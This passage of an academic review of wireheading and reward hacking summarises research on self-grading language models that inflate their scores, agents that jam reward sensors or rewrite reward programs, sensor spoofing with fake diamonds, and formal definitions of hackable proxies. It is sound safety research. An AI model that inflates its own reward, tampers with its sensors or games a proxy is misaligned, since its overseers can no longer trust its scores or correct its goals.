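In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested whether ordinary training leads a much simpler learner to make the reward seeker's choice. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. After each answer, the model graded its own work from 0 to 1. This grade was the reward in one version of the training, while in another the model still graded itself but the reward came from an external score.

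The prediction follows from a short calculation. If honest work receives a reward of at most *r* < 1 per step and a top grade always receives 1, then giving a top grade beats any honest action by at least 1 − *r*. The assumptions contain most of this conclusion, so the experiment mainly tests whether 500 rounds of training are enough for a model to find the option with the higher reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries and the grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. The average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect. Control over the reward therefore accounts for around 0.37 of the inflation, and the rest is overconfidence that the models showed anyway. On film reviews, where the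 right answer is clearer, the inflation was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic while still getting 75 per cent of the answers right.

A network that adapts by becoming more confident is the closest equivalent in a robot, because its confidence is both its output and its score. Most robots cannot set their score so directly. An arm that learns from a success classifier has to find a movement that the classifier misjudges, which takes more trials. The result for ungraded rewards applies more widely. Separating a robot's self-assessment from its training removes the reason to inflate the assessment but does not make it accurate. The experiment used only two small models and three tasks, so it does not show how the effect changes as learners become more capable.

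### Utility defined on a model of the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied to Ring and Orseau that an agent's utility should depend on what its model of the world implies is true, not directly on what it observes. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their actual state, and a film in which they looked happy would not change his belief.

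One of his worked examples amounts to a light that keeps its state for four steps and is then reset at random. The agent earns 1 whenever its last action matched the light's current state. It can watch the light or replace its view with a picture of its choosing. If it watches, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, an average of 0.875. Faking the view would make it lose track of the light and lower its average to 0.5. The agent keeps watching because its model includes the fact that it faked the picture, so a faked picture would give it no evidence about the light.

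This depends on the light being partly random. If the light followed a fixed pattern, an agent that had learned the pattern could fake its view without losing any utility. The designers also have to specify, before the model exists, what the agent should care about. Hibbard's example uses "the environment variable that is observed", and the learned model has to contain something that fits this description. He acknowledges that a specification may match nothing, and he supports his proposal with two examples rather than a general proof. A shorter text on the same proposal, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the agent needs an accurate model but argues that agents without one have simpler problems, like those of a person who may shoot himself because he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

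For a robot that is still learning to see, getting an accurate model is the whole difficulty. Hibbard's agent chooses the model *q* that maximises

*P*(*h* | *q*) *ρ*(*q*)

where *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that the model gives to the history and *ρ*(*q*) is higher for shorter programs. His history consists of raw observations, which the agent cannot revise afterwards. Now suppose an encoder processes the observations first, and training adjusts both the encoder and the model to make this product large. Over 1,000 steps the light is reset 250 times, so even the true model gives the history a probability of only 2⁻²⁵⁰. If the encoder turns every image into zero, the program "always zero" is very short and gives the history a probability of 1. The rule for choosing an accurate model now favours collapse, and the collapsed model contains no light for the specification to match.

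A partly collapsed encoder could be worse. If it keeps information about the wallpaper but discards the light, "the variable that is observed" matches the wallpaper. Because the wallpaper never changes, the agent predicts it perfectly and earns 1 at every step, more than the 0.875 it could earn by watching the light. Hibbard's proposal can stop an agent from faking its input, but it can't recover relevant information that the encoder has already discarded. A model that has to account for every pixel would avoid complete collapse, but it would again use capacity on details the robot doesn't need.

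### Treating the reward as evidence

Writing a specification for a learned model is especially hard if nobody can interpret the model. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) instead keeps an ordinary reward from a person or program, which the agent treats as evidence about an unknown true utility function *u*. The agent has two sets of beliefs about the reward *r* in a state *s*. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that it will observe *r*, including through a sensor it has tampered with. *C*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the true utility function assigns *r* to that state. The agent may take an action only if *B* and *C* agree in every state that the action might lead to.

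In the chess example, the agent assigns a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. Without the restriction, the agent creates evidence for the utility function that is easier to satisfy by losing on purpose and jamming its reward sensor at +1. It takes a reward of +1 after a loss as proof that losing is good, so it expects a utility of 1.

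The restriction rules this out. With a jammed sensor the agent is certain to observe +1, so *B* is 1, but *C* is only one-third. Losing with a working sensor is allowed, but its expected utility is ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1, or −⅓, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that for permitted actions *a*, the agent's value reduces to

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) *C*(*u*) *u*(*s*)

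with the sum over states and utility functions. The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with it.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It assumes that *B* and *C* agree wherever the sensor works and that at least one action is permitted. To show that the agent also learns the right utility function, Everitt and Hutter assume that sensors go wrong only if the agent deliberately interferes with them. The candidate utility functions must not favour tampered sensors, or the agent could tamper for that reason. The restriction on actions also lets some faults through, such as a sensor stuck at 0 in the neutral position, where both candidates give 0.

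In a small simulation with 20 states, the restricted agent worked as intended, while an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the highest reward. But to make *B* and *C* agree, Everitt and Hutter used two states where they knew the sensor worked. A robot without external feedback has nobody to identify such states or supply the original reward.

### Removing the path to the score

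Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse these proposals in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show which variables affect which others. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable for the sake of reward only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to its reward. The diagram can therefore rule out this reason for tampering, but a path does not prove that the agent has such a reason.

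In one example, a simulated agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward program mistakenly rewards it for collecting rocks. A user corrects the program if the agent passes by, but the agent can also change the program's settings itself. An ordinary reward maximiser changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects both.

One fix is to have the agent judge all future plans by its current reward program, so that changing the program brings no extra reward. If the agent anticipates that the user's correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. But if it plans as though its current program will stay the same, it has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

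For this second kind of planning, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions and that the reward depends on the state of the world, not on the program's later settings. For an agent that anticipates corrections, they also assume that the reward program gives no information about how the world will change. Otherwise, the agent might alter the program just to learn from the user's reaction.

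An agent can also give the reward program false input without changing the program itself. In another version of the simulation, the agent can cover its view with fake diamonds, which Everitt and colleagues compare to little pictures taped to a camera lens. A reward function that depends on the full history of actions and observations could prevent this by rewarding only one correct sequence of actions, but designers who knew that sequence could program it directly.

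Hibbard's proposal is the more practical remedy. Everitt and colleagues find that an agent rewarded for its beliefs has no reason to tamper with its predictive model, provided it plans as though the model won't change, the reward function is fixed, and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. This works only if the reward function decodes the beliefs correctly. One model might store 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour. A robot whose encoder keeps learning can have the same problem without any tampering, because training may change the coordinates of its representation.

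The diagrams describe how an agent chooses actions, not how gradient descent changes an encoder, but a similar check is still useful for encoder training. If the score depends on the encoder's weights and gradient descent follows that dependence, training can change the encoder to improve the score. Zarifis and colleagues removed one such path by keeping the forecast error from adjusting their robot arms' encoder.

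### When a proxy is safe to optimise

An agent that leaves its sensors and reward program alone can still do badly if the reward measures the wrong thing. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe in this respect. Let *J*(*π*) be the total reward that a policy *π* can expect. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies *π* and *π*′ with

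*J*_proxy(*π*) < *J*_proxy(*π*′) and *J*_true(*π*) > *J*_true(*π*′)

so that moving from *π* to *π*′ improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy leaves out the kitchen. This is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because any change that raises the proxy adds at least 1 from the attic and bedroom and loses at most 1 in the kitchen. If the proxy leaves out the bedroom too, it isn't safe, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. For a proxy to be safe here, the rooms it leaves out can't be worth more in total than any single room it includes.

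Even the safe proxy fails if the robot can choose how often to clean each room:

| | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Proxy without kitchen | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60% of days | Never | Never | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Policy B | 50% of days | Never | Every day | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy favours A, although B is much better for the owner.

The main theorem generalises this. If the robot can use any policy, including one that chooses actions at random with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because *J* is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each state, so every reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The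 result still holds if the robot considers only policies close to optimal, or only policies nearly free of randomness.

For any finite set of policies, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. Restricting what a robot can do may therefore make an imperfect score safe. The PR2 was restricted in this way because its movements were fixed.

An encoder's weights vary continuously, so it can usually give up a little accuracy on small objects to gain a little on large ones. This suggests that most proxies for good perception are hackable too, but only by analogy, because the theorem covers actions in a world with finitely many states. The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because a single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never find it. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change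 would do a lot of good but score badly on clean dishes. That makes clean dishes a hackable proxy, but the flaw doesn't matter in practice. A hackable proxy may work well for a long time, especially if training stops early.

### What unlabelled data cannot determine

These results assume a true reward or utility to compare the proxy with. For perception, the right description would have a separate number for each thing that varies in the scene. In 2019, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone cannot determine this description.

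Suppose a lamp's brightness *z*₁ and the distance to a wall *z*₂ vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now mix them:

*y*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *y*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2

The new numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A decoder that starts by undoing the mixture produces the same images with the same probabilities. So a cost calculated from the images and the distribution of the representation cannot favour (*z*₁, *z*₂) over (*y*₁, *y*₂), even though neither *y*₁ nor *y*₂ stands for anything in the room.

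The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with smooth distributions. The proof stretches each factor separately until it follows a bell curve, rotates the result, and then reverses the stretching. Rotation doesn't change a bell-shaped cloud that has the same width in every direction, so the mixed factors have the same joint distribution as the originals. Every angle gives a different mixture, so infinitely many mixtures have this distribution.

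The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. The methods mostly achieved the statistical properties that their cost functions rewarded, but the researchers found no reliable way to tell, without labels, which models had separated the factors well.

A mixed representation can still be useful, because it contains all the original information and a controller can learn to undo the mixture. The same study found no clear sign that separated factors made later tasks easier to learn. But mixing matters if the robot has to discard some of its numbers, or if a designer needs to refer to one of them. In the example, a specification such as "the distance to the wall" would match neither *y*₁ nor *y*₂.

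Further assumptions can make the factors identifiable, usually up to their order and scale:

- **The shape of the distributions.** If the sensors simply add up the factors in different proportions, it is enough that at most one factor follows a bell curve. Two factors spread evenly over a range fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which one coordinate limits the other, so the mixed numbers are no longer independent.
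- **Changes over time.** Suppose successive values have a correlation of 0.9 for the lamp and 0.5 for the distance. Both mixtures then have a correlation of 0.7, so looking for the slowest feature recovers the lamp. If the two correlations were equal, this would not work. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) proved a related result for factors that combine in more complicated ways, provided their statistics differ enough between stretches of time.
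- **Pairs of images.** In 2020, Locatello and colleagues showed that pairs of images can be enough if some factors stay the same within each pair and the learner knows how many have changed.

A robot can produce such pairs by moving one joint and keeping everything else still. But it has to assume that nothing else in the room changed, and it can't confirm this with the representation it is trying to learn.

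### Whether one number can be enough

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, doubts that a single score can produce good perception. He was answering Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who had argued that a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to develop perception, memory and social skills. Glukhov replies that the robot might instead get rid of everything that makes a mess, including the utensils, the pets and the children. To prevent this, people would have to supply constraints and update them whenever a new pet or child joined the household.

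He also argues that real rewards have several dimensions that often conflict, and that the way to settle these conflicts is "likely exogenous to the agent", meaning it probably comes from outside. Perception involves many such conflicts. A second look at a wine glass takes time, and looking closely at the glass means not watching the floor. Missing a crack and reporting one that isn't there also have different consequences. Seconds, energy and errors have no common unit until someone decides how to trade them off. Even within a single cost function, Shiba and colleagues had to set the weights of their penalties by hand.

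Any robot that consistently trades time against breakages acts as if it measured both in a common unit. If it spends two extra seconds to reduce the risk of breaking a glass by one percentage point, but won't spend three, it has valued that reduction at between two and three seconds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single number. A task can also supply the unit. If the robot has an hour to wash as many glasses as possible, it can measure both lost time and breakages by how much they reduce the number of clean glasses.

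This answers the claim that no common scale could exist, though Skalse and colleagues cite a result by Abel and colleagues (2021) that the usual kind of reward function, which depends only on the current state and action, cannot express every possible ranking of policies. The reply doesn't determine which scale is right. A robot with no task beyond seeing well could use any exchange rate consistently, including one that weights saving energy so heavily that its best policy is to switch off the camera.
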